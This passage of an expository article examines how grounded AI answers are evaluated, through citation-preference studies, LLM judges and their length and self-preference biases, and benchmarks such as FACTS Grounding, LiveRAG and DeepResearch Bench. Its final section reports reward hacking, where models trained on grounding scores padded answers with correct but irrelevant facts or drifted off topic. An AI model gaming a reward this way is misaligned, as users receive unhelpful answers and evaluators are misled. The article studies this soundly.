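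But the two websites differed in other ways. In SciArena, both models received the same 30 passages from scientific papers, and software removed headings and bullet points, so voters had fewer superficial differences to go by. In Search Arena, the models ran their own searches on the open web. The measurements may differ too. SciArena's 0.155 and −0.154 are nearly equal and opposite, as they would be if they measured shares of the same citations. If so, they are a single finding and aren't directly comparable with Search Arena's coefficients, which use counts. Showing the same answers to both groups of voters could separate these explanations, but neither study did this.

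Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes together with 169 expert comparisons from another dataset, ResearchQA. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured by entropy:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2, and one that cites a single paper four times has a diversity of 0. People preferred more diverse citations but fewer of them. In SciArena, an increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, and the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5. In ResearchQA, the changes were +11.7 and −6.5 points.

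This result seems to conflict with the small positive coefficient that SciArena reports for the number of citations, although both come from largely the same votes. The results probably differ because the two analyses held different variables constant. If the number of citations rises while diversity stays fixed, the extra citations mostly repeat sources the answer has already cited. The result therefore suggests that voters dislike repeated sources rather than citations in general.

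In ResearchQA, Hou and colleagues could count mismatches between the citation numbers in an answer's text and its reference list. A one-standard-deviation increase in these mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points. Readers can see these mismatches without opening a source. Hou and colleagues didn't measure whether citations supported the claims they were attached to.

### How a language model judges an answer

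Expert votes are expensive, so most evaluations now use a model judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's answer. A pairwise comparison works like this:

1. The judge receives the question, two answers labelled A and B, and instructions on what to consider. The prompt that Hou and colleagues used lists relevance, accuracy, clarity and appropriate use of citations, without saying how to weigh them.
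2. The judge replies with one letter.
3. The evaluator repeats the comparison with the answers in the opposite order, because many judges favour a position. If the two verdicts differ, the pair usually counts as a tie.
4. The share of comparisons that a model wins is its win rate, which can also serve as a training signal.

With a rubric, the judge grades one answer at a time on a scale described in the prompt. In one prompt from *Play Favorites* (2025), the judge gives an explanation and then one of five verdicts, from "none is faithful" to "all is faithful". Rubric grades can show that two answers are both bad, which a forced choice between them can't. But comparisons pick up smaller differences, as they did when Wu and colleagues tested judges on readability.

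A well-known problem is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, which *Play Favorites* offers a statistical method for measuring. A high score for its own answers isn't enough to show bias, because they may really be better. A simple check compares the judge's scores with human ones:

self-preference = (judge's score − human score, for its own answers) − (judge's score − human score, for other models' answers)

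Suppose a language model judge gives its own answers 4.5 on average and other models' answers 4.0, while people give the same answers 4.2 and 4.0. The judge's self-preference is (4.5 − 4.2) − (4.0 − 4.0) = 0.3. Subtracting the second difference removes any leniency the judge shows towards all answers. The result still depends on the human scores being right, and people have biases too.

Length is another known bias, though its direction varies. Hou and colleagues found that three of four open-weight judges favoured longer answers on ResearchQA, by 6 to 11 points per standard deviation. The fourth, Skywork, which was trained specifically as a judge, showed no such preference. Human experts favoured longer answers even more on the same dataset, by 21 points. On SciArena, human experts showed no significant preference, while the general-purpose judges again favoured longer answers. An instruction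 meant to counteract the bias left at least 97% of the verdicts unchanged.

The judges couldn't open the cited sources to check whether they supported the claims, but the appearance of the references still affected their choices. When Hou and colleagues changed the publication years in a reference list to wrong past ones, all four judges became less likely to choose that answer. Impossible future years had a smaller effect. Swapping the web links between references, so that each led to the wrong page, lowered preference by only 2 to 4 points.

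### Testing judges with constructed failures

Votes show whether a judge agrees with people overall, but not which faults it misses. GroUSE, the benchmark by Muller and colleagues mentioned earlier, tests for particular faults. It covers seven ways in which an answer based on sources can fail:

1. The answer contains irrelevant information.
2. The sources don't answer the question, but the model answers anyway.
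3. The answer omits relevant information that the sources contain.
4. The model wrongly says that the sources don't answer the question.
5. The model rightly says so, but adds unrelated information.
6. A correct fact has a missing or wrong citation.
7. The answer distorts a source or makes an unsupported claim.

A grounding score would probably catch only the last two, plus the second if the model invented its answer. The benchmark has nine questions with 16 tests each. The tests for a question differ slightly in the sources or the answer, and each one specifies which grades are acceptable. For instance, if an answer leaves out some relevant information, the judge must lower its grade for completeness but still give full marks for relevance. Seven of the 16 test types contain good answers, so a judge can't pass by being harsh.

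The table also gives each judge's rank correlation with GPT-4, the strongest judge tested, on a separate set of 200 answers.

| Judge | Relevance grades correct (%) | Completeness grades correct (%) | All grades correct (%) | Correlation with GPT-4, relevance | Correlation with GPT-4, completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.3 | 92.4 | 96.2 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 91.7 | 88.9 | 95.0 | – | – |
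| Llama-3 8b, fine-tuned | 88.9 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3 70b | 90.3 | 63.9 | 79.2 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Mixtral 8x7b | 81.3 | 61.1 | 74.7 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7b | 61.8 | 25.0 | 55.0 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Prometheus 2 7b | 72.2 | 41.7 | 52.8 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Agreement with a stronger judge was a poor guide to whether a judge recognises faults. Prometheus 2 8x7b, a version of Mixtral 8x7b trained to evaluate answers, agreed with GPT-4 more closely than Mixtral did on relevance and completeness. Yet it did much worse on the tests, scoring 25% on completeness against Mixtral's 61%.

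This can happen because rank correlation only compares order. Suppose GPT-4 gives three answers 1, 3 and 5, and another judge gives them 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is perfect, but the second judge did not give the worst answer the lowest grade or the best answer the highest. Such a judge may be good enough for ranking systems, but not for a developer who wants to block answers below a certain grade.

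Muller and colleagues also trained the small Llama-3 8b on about 1,000 of GPT-4's evaluations, which raised its pass rate from 40% to 81%. GroUSE is limited as a test of judges because it concentrates on clear-cut cases and draws mainly on Wikipedia. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Prometheus, whose training covered grades from 1 to 5 but not the yes-or-no verdicts that some tests require. That can't fully explain Prometheus's results on relevance and completeness, which use a scale from 1 to 5.

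### Irrelevance and unhelpfulness in newer tests

Later benchmarks use harder cases. In *Does Context Matter?*, Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) built 2,000 pairs of answers in which one is better for a known reason. For some of the conciseness tests, a language model inserted quotations from the source into a good answer without changing its substance. The resulting worse answer was fully supported but padded. For some of the completeness tests, the model removed part of an answer and expanded the rest to keep the length similar.

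The best of the 20 judges, OpenAI's o1, chose correctly in 55.3% of cases. A choice counted only if the judge made it with the two answers shown in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. Judges had to consider first whether declining to answer was right, then faithfulness, then completeness, then conciseness. This ranking of criteria settles which answer wins when one is more faithful and the other more complete, but it can reward the wrong one. Applied strictly to the leaflet, it would put answer B, which has nothing the patient asked for, above answer A.

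*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) ran open-weight models and specialist reward models on the same benchmark. Most scored only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. Many favoured shorter answers, so they did well on conciseness and badly on completeness. A judge that always chose the shorter answer would get most conciseness pairs right without recognising any irrelevant material. Many models also preferred an attempted answer to a refusal when the sources were insufficient. Training on pairs of better and worse answers improved most of these results.

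Language model judges also agree only modestly with experts on real questions. On 2,000 of the SciArena votes, the best judge, o3, matched the experts 65.1% of the time, while experts matched each other 82% of the time. Newer models may do better. Experts don't always agree that often. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts who ranked research reports on computer science agreed on only 55% of comparisons. A judge can't be expected to match a single expert more often than other experts do.

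Hwang and colleagues compared these rankings with a score based on a model judge. The correlation was 0.25 for single reports and at least 0.40 for whole systems, because averaging cancels some of the disagreement. They conclude that overall preferences are the best way to rank systems, but that checking a particular quality requires asking annotators about it.

Hwang and colleagues' benchmark measures relevance by having a judge flag every paragraph of a report that doesn't directly address the question. The score is the share of paragraphs not flagged. They added this measure because they noticed that research agents strayed off topic more often than they made things up. Unlike a win rate, the flags show a developer which paragraphs to cut.

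### The opposite weakness

The patient would probably choose A from the original four answers about the leaflet, although the stricter grounding score ranked it last. She would make the same choice whether or not A's remark about blood tests was in the leaflet, unless she looked it up.

Preference scores therefore have the opposite weakness to grounding scores. They can reflect how useful an answer seems on reading, but may miss an unsupported claim that looks convincing. Li and Aral came close to testing this directly when they changed only whether the links were valid and found no effect on trust.

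The weakness of preference scores is easier to reduce than that of grounding scores, because it depends on how the judge works. If a grounding score is calculated without reference to the question, applying it more carefully won't fix that. Researchers who know the literature seem to notice bad citations, and a model judge could open the cited pages. But checking sources adds to a task that is already slow. The experts in the study by Hwang and colleagues needed 45 to 50 minutes to rank three reports, even though they weren't required to verify any citations.

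## Ways of combining grounding with other measures of quality

Evaluators often measure support together with another quality, because a grounding score can miss an empty answer and a preference score can miss an unsupported one. TruthfulQA, a 2021 benchmark of questions that many people answer wrongly, counts how many answers are true and how many are both true and informative. A model that replied "I have no comment" to every question would get a perfect score on the first measure and zero on the second. In 2022 DeepMind tested GopherCite, a system that backed its answers with quotations from web pages. Human raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply to the question and whether the quotation supported it, and an answer counted as good only if it met both criteria.

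Later benchmarks combine their measures in several ways, and the formula can decide which answer wins.

### Four designs

Let S be the share of an answer's claims that the source supports, and C its coverage. An eligibility gate gives credit only to answers that pass two tests:

gate = 1 if S = 1 and the answer addresses the request, and 0 otherwise

A harmonic mean, the formula behind F1@K, gives a score between 0 and 1:

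harmonic mean = 2SC / (S + C)

A weighted sum uses a weight w, also between 0 and 1:

weighted sum = wS + (1 − w)C

The remaining option is to publish S and C side by side and leave them uncombined.

The designs differ in how far a strength can make up for a weakness. A weighted sum always allows this, at a fixed rate. With equal weights, ten extra points of support cancel out ten missing points of coverage, however little the answer covers. The harmonic mean allows less offsetting as the two scores move apart. If S is support and C is coverage, a small gain in coverage raises the combined score (S/C)² times as much as the same gain in support, or nine times as much when S = 0.9 and C = 0.3. A zero on either measure makes the combined score zero. A gate allows no offsetting. Reporting the scores separately lets the reader decide how far one makes up for the other.

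For the four answers about the painkiller leaflet, the results are:

| Answer | Support | Coverage | Gate | Harmonic mean | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 1.00 | fail | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.00 | fail | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.00 | fail | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| D | 1.00 | 1.00 | pass | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The average gives B and C half marks even though they tell the patient nothing she asked about. It ranks them below A only because of the weights. If w is the weight on support, A scores 1 − 0.2w and B scores w, so B overtakes A once w exceeds 5/6. The harmonic mean puts A well ahead of B and C. The gate fails all three, although A contains everything the patient needs. A milder gate would test only whether the answer addresses the request and keep support as a fraction, which would give A 0.80 and B and C zero.

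D gets full marks in every column because neither S nor C depends on the order of the claims, so no formula that combines only those two can take the order into account. If an evaluator added a structure score based on how far the patient has to read, D might score 3/16, or 0.19, because she has to read about 16 of its claims when three would be enough. The harmonic mean of all three measures would then be 0.41 for D and, if A's needed facts come first, 0.92 for A, which would reverse the order of the top two answers.

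The result also depends on whether the evaluator combines the scores before or after averaging over many answers. If half of a system's answers are fully supported but have no coverage, and the other half have full coverage but no support, average support and average coverage are both 0.5. The harmonic mean of those averages is also 0.5, although the harmonic mean for each answer is zero. Publishing the two averages side by side also doesn't show how many answers were good in both respects.

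### FACTS Grounding

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google benchmark built around an eligibility gate. The benchmark has 1,719 prompts, 859 of them private so that developers can't tune their models to them. Hired writers composed each prompt from a document found on the web, an instruction to answer only from that document, and a request, such as a question or a call for a summary. The documents average 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words) and run to 32,000. They include financial, medical and legal texts. The researchers removed requests that called for creativity, mathematics or expert knowledge.

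Scoring works as follows:

1. Three model judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each decide whether the response is fully grounded. A single ungrounded claim fails it.
2. The same three models each decide whether the response sufficiently addresses the request. It is ineligible only if all three say that it doesn't.
3. An ineligible response counts as inaccurate, even if its claims are all grounded.
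4. Each judge's score for a model is the percentage of responses that count as accurate, and the final score is the average over the three judges.

Using three judges reduces the effect of self-preference, which averaged 3.23% in this experiment.

Jacovi and colleagues added the gate because a model could get a high score with short, evasive responses. They illustrate this with three responses, all similar to answer C, that are fully grounded and nearly empty. One replies to a request for the main reasons a company's revenue fell with "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." Another, replying to a request for the causes of the Great Depression, says that it was a difficult time with many causes and effects. The third, replying to a request for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, calls it renewable and clean, "but it has some challenges too".

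| Model | Score before the gate | Score after the gate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.8 | 82.9 | −2.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 85.6 | 83.6 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.7 | 80.0 | −2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2 | 79.4 | −2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 79.8 | 78.8 | −1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 75.3 | 74.2 | −1.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 72.2 | 71.0 | −1.2 |
| o1-mini | 62.5 | 62.0 | −0.5 |
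| o1-preview | 62.1 | 61.7 | −0.4 |

Jacovi and colleagues report the reduction as 1% to 5%, although the averages in their tables fall by only 0.4 to 2.9 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash dropped from first place to second, but this means little by itself because it had led by only 0.2 points, with a margin of error of 1.7.

In the table, the four models with the highest grounding scores lost at least 2 points each, and the other five lost 1.2 or less. Some of this difference is automatic, because a response that has already failed for grounding has no credit left to lose. But the gate also removed a larger share of the grounding score from Gemini 1.5 Flash (about 3.4%) than from o1-preview (0.6%). Part of the top models' lead therefore seems to have come from grounded responses that the judges thought didn't address the request.

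### Whether the fault is rare or the gate lenient

A drop of at most 2.9 points could mean that models seldom evade a request, or that the judges seldom detect it when they do. Jacovi and colleagues tested the eligibility judges on 450 responses with human labels and published the judges' error rates for a "positive" class, but didn't say whether positive means eligible or ineligible.

The numbers settle this. Claude's accuracy was 68.2%, with a false positive rate of 16.3% and a false negative rate of 62.7%. If p is the share of positive responses in the test,

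0.682 = p × (1 − 0.627) + (1 − p) × (1 − 0.163)

which gives p = 1/3, or 150 of the 450 responses. The other two judges' figures give the same number. It follows that Claude labelled 105 responses as positive, Gemini 76 and GPT-4o 45. If positive meant eligible, the judges would have rejected between 77% and 90% of the test responses, which is hard to square with a gate that hardly changes the leaderboard. Positive must mean ineligible.

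| Eligibility judge | Ineligible responses missed (%) | Eligible responses wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.7 | 16.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.0 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4o | 80.7 | 5.3 |

Each judge missed most of the responses it was supposed to catch, and requiring all three to agree makes the filter even more lenient. GPT-4o caught 19.3% of the ineligible responses, so the three together can't have caught more than that. If their errors were independent, they would have caught only about 2%. But the rule also protects good responses. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 5.3% of them, so the three together can't have wrongly disqualified more than that. Jacovi and colleagues chose the rule to keep the benchmark focused on grounding and filter out only the worst responses.

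The small change in scores is therefore poor evidence that the fault is rare. Suppose every disqualification on the leaderboard was correct and the gate caught 19.3% of the cases. Gemini 1.5 Flash's loss of 2.9 points would then imply that about 15% of its responses were grounded but ineligible, and more if the gate caught less. The gate is clearly lenient, but false alarms could still account for the whole 2.9 points, so the true share could be anywhere from close to zero to well above 15%. A third of the test set's responses were ineligible, but the researchers may have chosen the set to include many failures, so it doesn't show how common the fault was among these models.

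The eligibility check is also limited because its judges see the request and the response but not the document. Jacovi and colleagues tried including the document, and the judges then missed even more of the ineligible responses, between 74% and 92%. Without the document, a judge can recognise a vague response but can't tell what a specific one has left out. A response that gave only one of the document's five causes of the Great Depression would probably pass.

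Among responses that clear that low bar, the scoring still favours short ones, because a single unsupported claim fails the whole response. If each claim has a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others, a response with 5 claims passes 90% of the time and one with 20 claims passes 67% of the time. The judges' leniency on grounding reduces this advantage somewhat. In a separate test on 402 responses, they accepted between 32% and 56% of the ungrounded ones.

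### The December 2025 version

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the prompts and the gate but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and revised the judges' instructions. The new judges are stronger models, but their published precision and recall on 320 human-labelled responses imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted about half of the ungrounded responses and GPT-5 about a third. GPT-5 also rejected 27% of the grounded ones.

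The new version makes grounding one of four benchmarks. The others test answers to questions about images, factual recall without sources, and the use of a search engine. The overall FACTS Score is the unweighted average of the four benchmark scores.

| Model | Grounding | FACTS Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 68.8 |
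| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 51.3 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 52.0 |

These results predate the models of 2026, and they can't be compared with the earlier results because the judges changed. Cheng and colleagues publish only scores with the gate applied, so it isn't clear whether the gate affected newer models more or less than older ones.

Models with similar average scores can differ widely in grounding. OpenAI's o3 scored 26 points lower than Claude 4.5 Opus on grounding but finished just above it overall, because it did much better on factual recall. The overall ranking would mislead a hospital that wanted summaries of its own documents. Cheng and colleagues say that analysing the four tasks separately gives the most complete picture, and that they provide the average to make comparison easier.

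Their image benchmark has a stronger second condition than the grounding gate. Human annotators wrote a list of essential facts for each question, and a response counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts neither the list, the image nor common knowledge. (When they checked the judge against people, they counted a response as covering the facts if it stated at least half of them.) The published table gives both pass rates as well as the joint one:

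| Model | Covers essential facts (%) | No contradiction (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7 | 58.8 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5 | 59.9 | 64.7 | 44.1 |
| Grok 4 | 57.8 | 32.0 | 25.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 passed both the coverage and contradiction tests on similar shares of questions, Gemini by covering more and GPT-5 by contradicting less. The separate pass rates for the two tests don't determine how often a model passes both. If coverage and contradiction were unrelated, Gemini would have passed both tests on about 40% of questions (0.677 × 0.588), but it did so on 46.9%.

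### Correctness and faithfulness in LiveRAG

The 2025 LiveRAG competition used a harmonic mean for one of its scores and measured grounding separately. The organisers' report, *SIGIR 2025* (Carmel, Filice and colleagues, 2025), describes how 25 teams answered 500 questions in two hours, all using the same small language model to write their answers. A model judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then split each answer and a reference answer into claims, and labelled each claim direct, useful or useless.

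Coverage compares the answer with the reference. A reference claim c gets v(c) = 1 if the answer implies it, 0 if the answer neither implies nor contradicts it, and −1 if the answer contradicts it. Then

coverage = 0.7 × (average v over direct claims) + 0.3 × (average v over useful claims)

Relatedness, the competition's measure of relevance, depends on the claims in the answer itself:

relatedness = (direct claims) / (direct claims + useless claims)

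Correctness is the harmonic mean of the two, converted to a scale from −1 to 2. In the judge prompt from *RAGtifier*, which uses the same scale, declining to answer gets 0 and a wrong answer gets −1, so a system scores higher by declining than by answering wrongly.

Faithfulness is the average score of the answer's claims and runs from −1 to 1. A claim scores 1 if a retrieved passage supports it, 0 if the passages neither support nor contradict it, and −1 if they contradict it. Answer A would get 0.8 because the leaflet doesn't mention extra blood tests. If the leaflet recommended them, it would contradict A's claim about them, and A would get 0.6.

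Relatedness also measures one of answer D's faults, its padding. If the judge classed D's seventeen surplus claims as useless, D would get 3/20 for relatedness, and the harmonic mean of that score and its perfect coverage would be only 0.26 before the conversion. Moving the three needed facts to the top wouldn't change that figure, because the formula doesn't take order into account.

However, a harmonic mean makes sense only for positive numbers, and this coverage score can be negative. With coverage of −0.5 and relatedness of 0.5, the calculation would divide by zero. Carmel and colleagues refer to an earlier benchmark for the scale but don't explain how they handled negative coverage.

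The organisers state that both correctness and faithfulness contributed to the final evaluation, but they ranked the teams by correctness in the published results and used it to choose the 13 teams for a final round of human assessment. Annotators in that round rated coverage, relatedness and general quality, but not grounding. One team, AugmentRAG-TUD, came second in its session on faithfulness, with 0.656, and last of 13 on correctness, with 0.533. Another team, BagBag, came sixth in the other session with a faithfulness score of −0.911. It had heavily shortened and summarised its passages before giving them to the model, which left little text to support the answers.

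A different formula would have changed the middle of the ranking. If both scores in AugmentRAG-TUD's session are rescaled to a range of 0 to 1 and averaged with equal weights, that team rises from thirteenth to ninth and a team from Johns Hopkins University falls from fourth to eighth. The top three teams keep their order because they did well on both measures.

A competition's scoring rule can settle a team's design decisions. *RMIT-ADM+S at the SIGIR 2025 LiveRAG Challenge* (Ran, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how the winning team chose between two versions of its system using 100 test questions. The versions tied on average relevance, the team's version of the correctness score. Compared question by question, one version did better on relevance 8 times and worse 7 times, and better on faithfulness 12 times and worse 14 times. The differences were tiny, but Ran and colleagues gave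 relevance priority and submitted that version.

### DeepResearch Bench and its two scores

Evaluations of long research reports usually publish separate scores for quality and citations. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) set 100 doctoral-level tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, and scored the two separately for the resulting reports.

The quality score, RACE, covers comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability. For each task, a model judge chooses how much each of the four should count, writes detailed criteria, and grades the report alongside a reference report on the same subject. The final score is

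RACE = (report's weighted score) / (report's weighted score + reference's weighted score)

Du and colleagues score each report against a reference report because judges who saw one report at a time gave nearly everything high marks. Scores are multiplied by 100, so a score of 50 means that the report is as good as the reference. Before grading, they also clean up the citation formatting, since long or complex citations can distort the judge's scores.

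The citation score, FACT, starts from pairs, each consisting of a statement and the web address cited for it. The software removes duplicates, fetches the pages, and has a second model decide whether each page supports its statement. Two figures result:

citation accuracy = (supported pairs) / (all pairs), averaged over the tasks

effective citations = (supported pairs over all tasks) / (number of tasks)

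A report with no citations gets an accuracy of zero for its task, so a system can't avoid errors by citing nothing.

| System | RACE | Citation accuracy (%) | Effective citations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.9 | 81.4 | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 47.0 | 78.0 | 40.8 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 90.2 | 31.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 40.7 | 93.7 | 32.5 |
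| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 40.2 | 39.4 | 8.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 28.5 | 94.0 | 9.8 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best citation accuracy of the 16 systems tested but the lowest-rated reports. Across all 16, the correlation between RACE and citation accuracy is about −0.26, so neither score predicts the other well. The gap between the two scores is wider for some later systems. *O-Researcher* (2026), by a team at the phone maker OPPO, lists a RACE score of 50.8 for an agent called OAgents-DR, higher than any system in the original test, and a citation accuracy of 37%. Kimi-K2 scored 44.5 on RACE with a citation accuracy of 6%. Judged by RACE alone, these systems' reports would seem about as good as Gemini's.

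Repeated citations can inflate FACT's scores, so its count of effective citations doesn't measure how much information a report contains. The software merges statements of the same fact only when they cite the same web address. Suppose a report has 10 pairs of statements and web addresses, of which 6 are supported. If the writer adds one fact and cites it to ten different pages that all confirm it, the report has 16 supported pairs out of 20. That one extra fact raises citation accuracy from 60% to 80% and effective citations from 6 to 16.

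Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Graphs*, report that DeepResearch Bench II replaces FACT with a score called InfoRecall, which they describe as a more direct measure of how much of the evidence a report covers. This change removes the reward for repeated citations, but readers still need a citation score to know whether the citations can be trusted. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) argues that RACE and FACT assess only the finished report and so reveal little about how well the agent searched and reasoned.

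### One number or several

Combining the measures into a single score has strong practical advantages. Someone choosing one system has to rank the candidates, and separate scores may not produce a ranking. Separate scores also let every company advertise the measure on which it came first. With a combined score, the evaluator at least commits to a rule before the results are known, and a gate or harmonic mean prevents a system from coming first with empty answers.

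The main objection is that the rule for combining scores contains value judgements that its users may not share. In RACE, a language model sets new weights for each task. In LiveRAG, the organisers decided that direct claims should count for 70% of coverage. The FACTS Score weights its four benchmarks equally, which is also a judgement, since few people need all four abilities to the same degree. A harmonic mean involves a judgement too, because its formula fixes how much a gain on each measure is worth.

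Weights matter less when the measures agree closely. Du and colleagues compared RACE with expert judgments on pairs of reports. The full method agreed with the experts on 71.3% of pairs, and a version without weights agreed on 71.1%. This is probably because a report that does well on depth usually does well on comprehensiveness too, so almost any weighting gives the same order. Removing the reference report had a larger effect, lowering agreement to 66.6%.

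Support and quality agree much less, so the choice of weights can change which system ranks first. If we average RACE and citation accuracy with equal weights for the 16 systems in the DeepResearch Bench table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes first with 67.2, ahead of Perplexity Deep Research with 66.2 and Gemini's agent with 65.2. Citation accuracy spans 55 points across the systems and RACE only 20, so this average mostly reflects citations. If both measures are first rescaled so that the worst system gets 0 and the best gets 1, Gemini's agent leads clearly, with 0.88 against 0.81 for OpenAI's. Both calculations use equal weights, and an evaluator could defend either one.

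Publishing the scores separately keeps this choice visible and shows developers what to repair. If one system is better on every measure, as the LiveRAG session winner was on correctness and faithfulness, nobody needs weights. If each system is better on some measures, the choice between them depends on the use. A lawyer who will check every citation may prefer a fuller report even if it has more errors. The patient on warfarin can't check, so she needs a system that answers her question and seldom adds unsupported remarks.

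But a pair of averages doesn't show whether the well-supported answers were also the useful ones. Of the designs described here, the image benchmark in the FACTS suite handles this best, because it publishes the pass rate for each test and the share of answers that pass both. A grounding benchmark could do the same by reporting average support, average coverage, and the share of answers that reach a stated minimum on both. An evaluator who still wants one ranking could add the range of weights over which it holds. For the leaflet, A beats B unless support counts for more than five sixths of the total.

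## What happens when models are trained to raise a grounding score

Developers also use grounding scores to train models. A gap in the score can then do more harm than in an evaluation, because training on the score changes what the model writes. Most models already answer the question they get, which may be part of why the eligibility gate in FACTS Grounding changed scores so little.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, software gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. In preference training, developers prepare pairs of answers and train the model to favour the better one in each pair.

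Suppose the reward is a grounding score, and a model writes four answers to one question. Three address the question and score 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50. The fourth drifts to a subject the model is more accurate on and scores 0.85. A common training method compares each reward with the group's average, here 0.55, so it makes the fourth answer more likely and the other three less likely. Over thousands of prompts, a model that occasionally drifted off topic can start to do so regularly.

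This is reward hacking, in which the score rises but the quality it should measure doesn't. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats it as a separate problem from the reward's accuracy, because a reward can fit the data people collected and still fail once a model is trained to maximise it.

### The Wikipedia article and the immigration lawyer

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2026, first appeared in 2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained a model to make fewer false statements in long answers. Their grounding score, VeriScore, extracts the checkable claims from an answer and looks for support in Google search results.

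In one thought experiment, a model recites the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question. Its answers would be accurate and detailed, and would score very well for both accuracy and detail, but they would be useless.

Something similar happened in their early experiments. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model replied that he is an immigration attorney, that details of his work were not readily available, and that it could provide information on immigration law instead. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer drifts from the question much as answer B did with the leaflet, but here the reward encouraged the drift, because general facts about the law were safer than further claims about Wildes, which risked being wrong.

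### A reward with three parts

To prevent this, Chen and colleagues combined three measures. With F for the number of supported claims in an answer and T for the number of all claims, the reward is:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

The first part is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The second part rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each extra claim worth less than the one before. W is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer to one by the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

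The table applies the formula, with λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1, to three invented answers. Only the long answer wins its comparison.

| | Short answer | Long answer | Recited Wikipedia article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 5 of 5 | 40 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Precision part | 0.833 | 0.784 | 0.980 |
| Detail part | 0.018 | 0.037 | 0.039 |
| Relevance part | 0 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Reward | 0.851 | 0.921 | 1.020 |

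The relevance bonus raises the long answer's score above the short one's. But the recited article still scores highest, because irrelevance can lower an answer's score by at most 0.1. The formula therefore doesn't rule out the outcome in the thought experiment. The formula can still work in practice, presumably because training compares answers to the same question. When those answers have similar precision, a bonus of 0.1 can determine which one the training favours.

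### What each part of the reward did

Chen and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained it to imitate the most precise of ten answers to each of 3,000 questions, then ran reinforcement learning on about 4,000 more. In the final test, GPT-4o compared each of its answers to six sets of prompts with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means the two models did equally well.

| Training | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
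|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |
| Preference training on precision | 67.8 | 25.7 | – | 37.8 |

Rewarding precision alone raised it by 24.7 points, but the win rate fell to 43.5%. The model's answers contained more supported claims than before, so it didn't raise precision just by saying less. The 1 in the denominator may have encouraged this, because an answer with one claim scores only 0.5 even if the claim is supported, while an answer with fifty supported claims and no unsupported ones scores 0.98.

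With the reward for detail, precision rose to 74.5% while the win rate fell to 36.9%. The rise in precision is surprising, because one would expect a model that makes more claims to make more mistakes. The explanation is padding, which raises precision just as extra facts about storage would have raised answer A's score. If a model gets five of ten claims about Leon Wildes right and then adds thirty correct facts about immigration law, its precision rises from 50% to 87.5%. The added claims raise the detail score too, but a judge who sees the question will notice that most of the answer is about something else.

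The averages fit this account. The model trained for detail as well as precision made 8.3 more supported claims per answer than the precision-only model, and only 0.4 more unsupported ones. Chen and colleagues looked more closely and found that general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question had inflated both measures.

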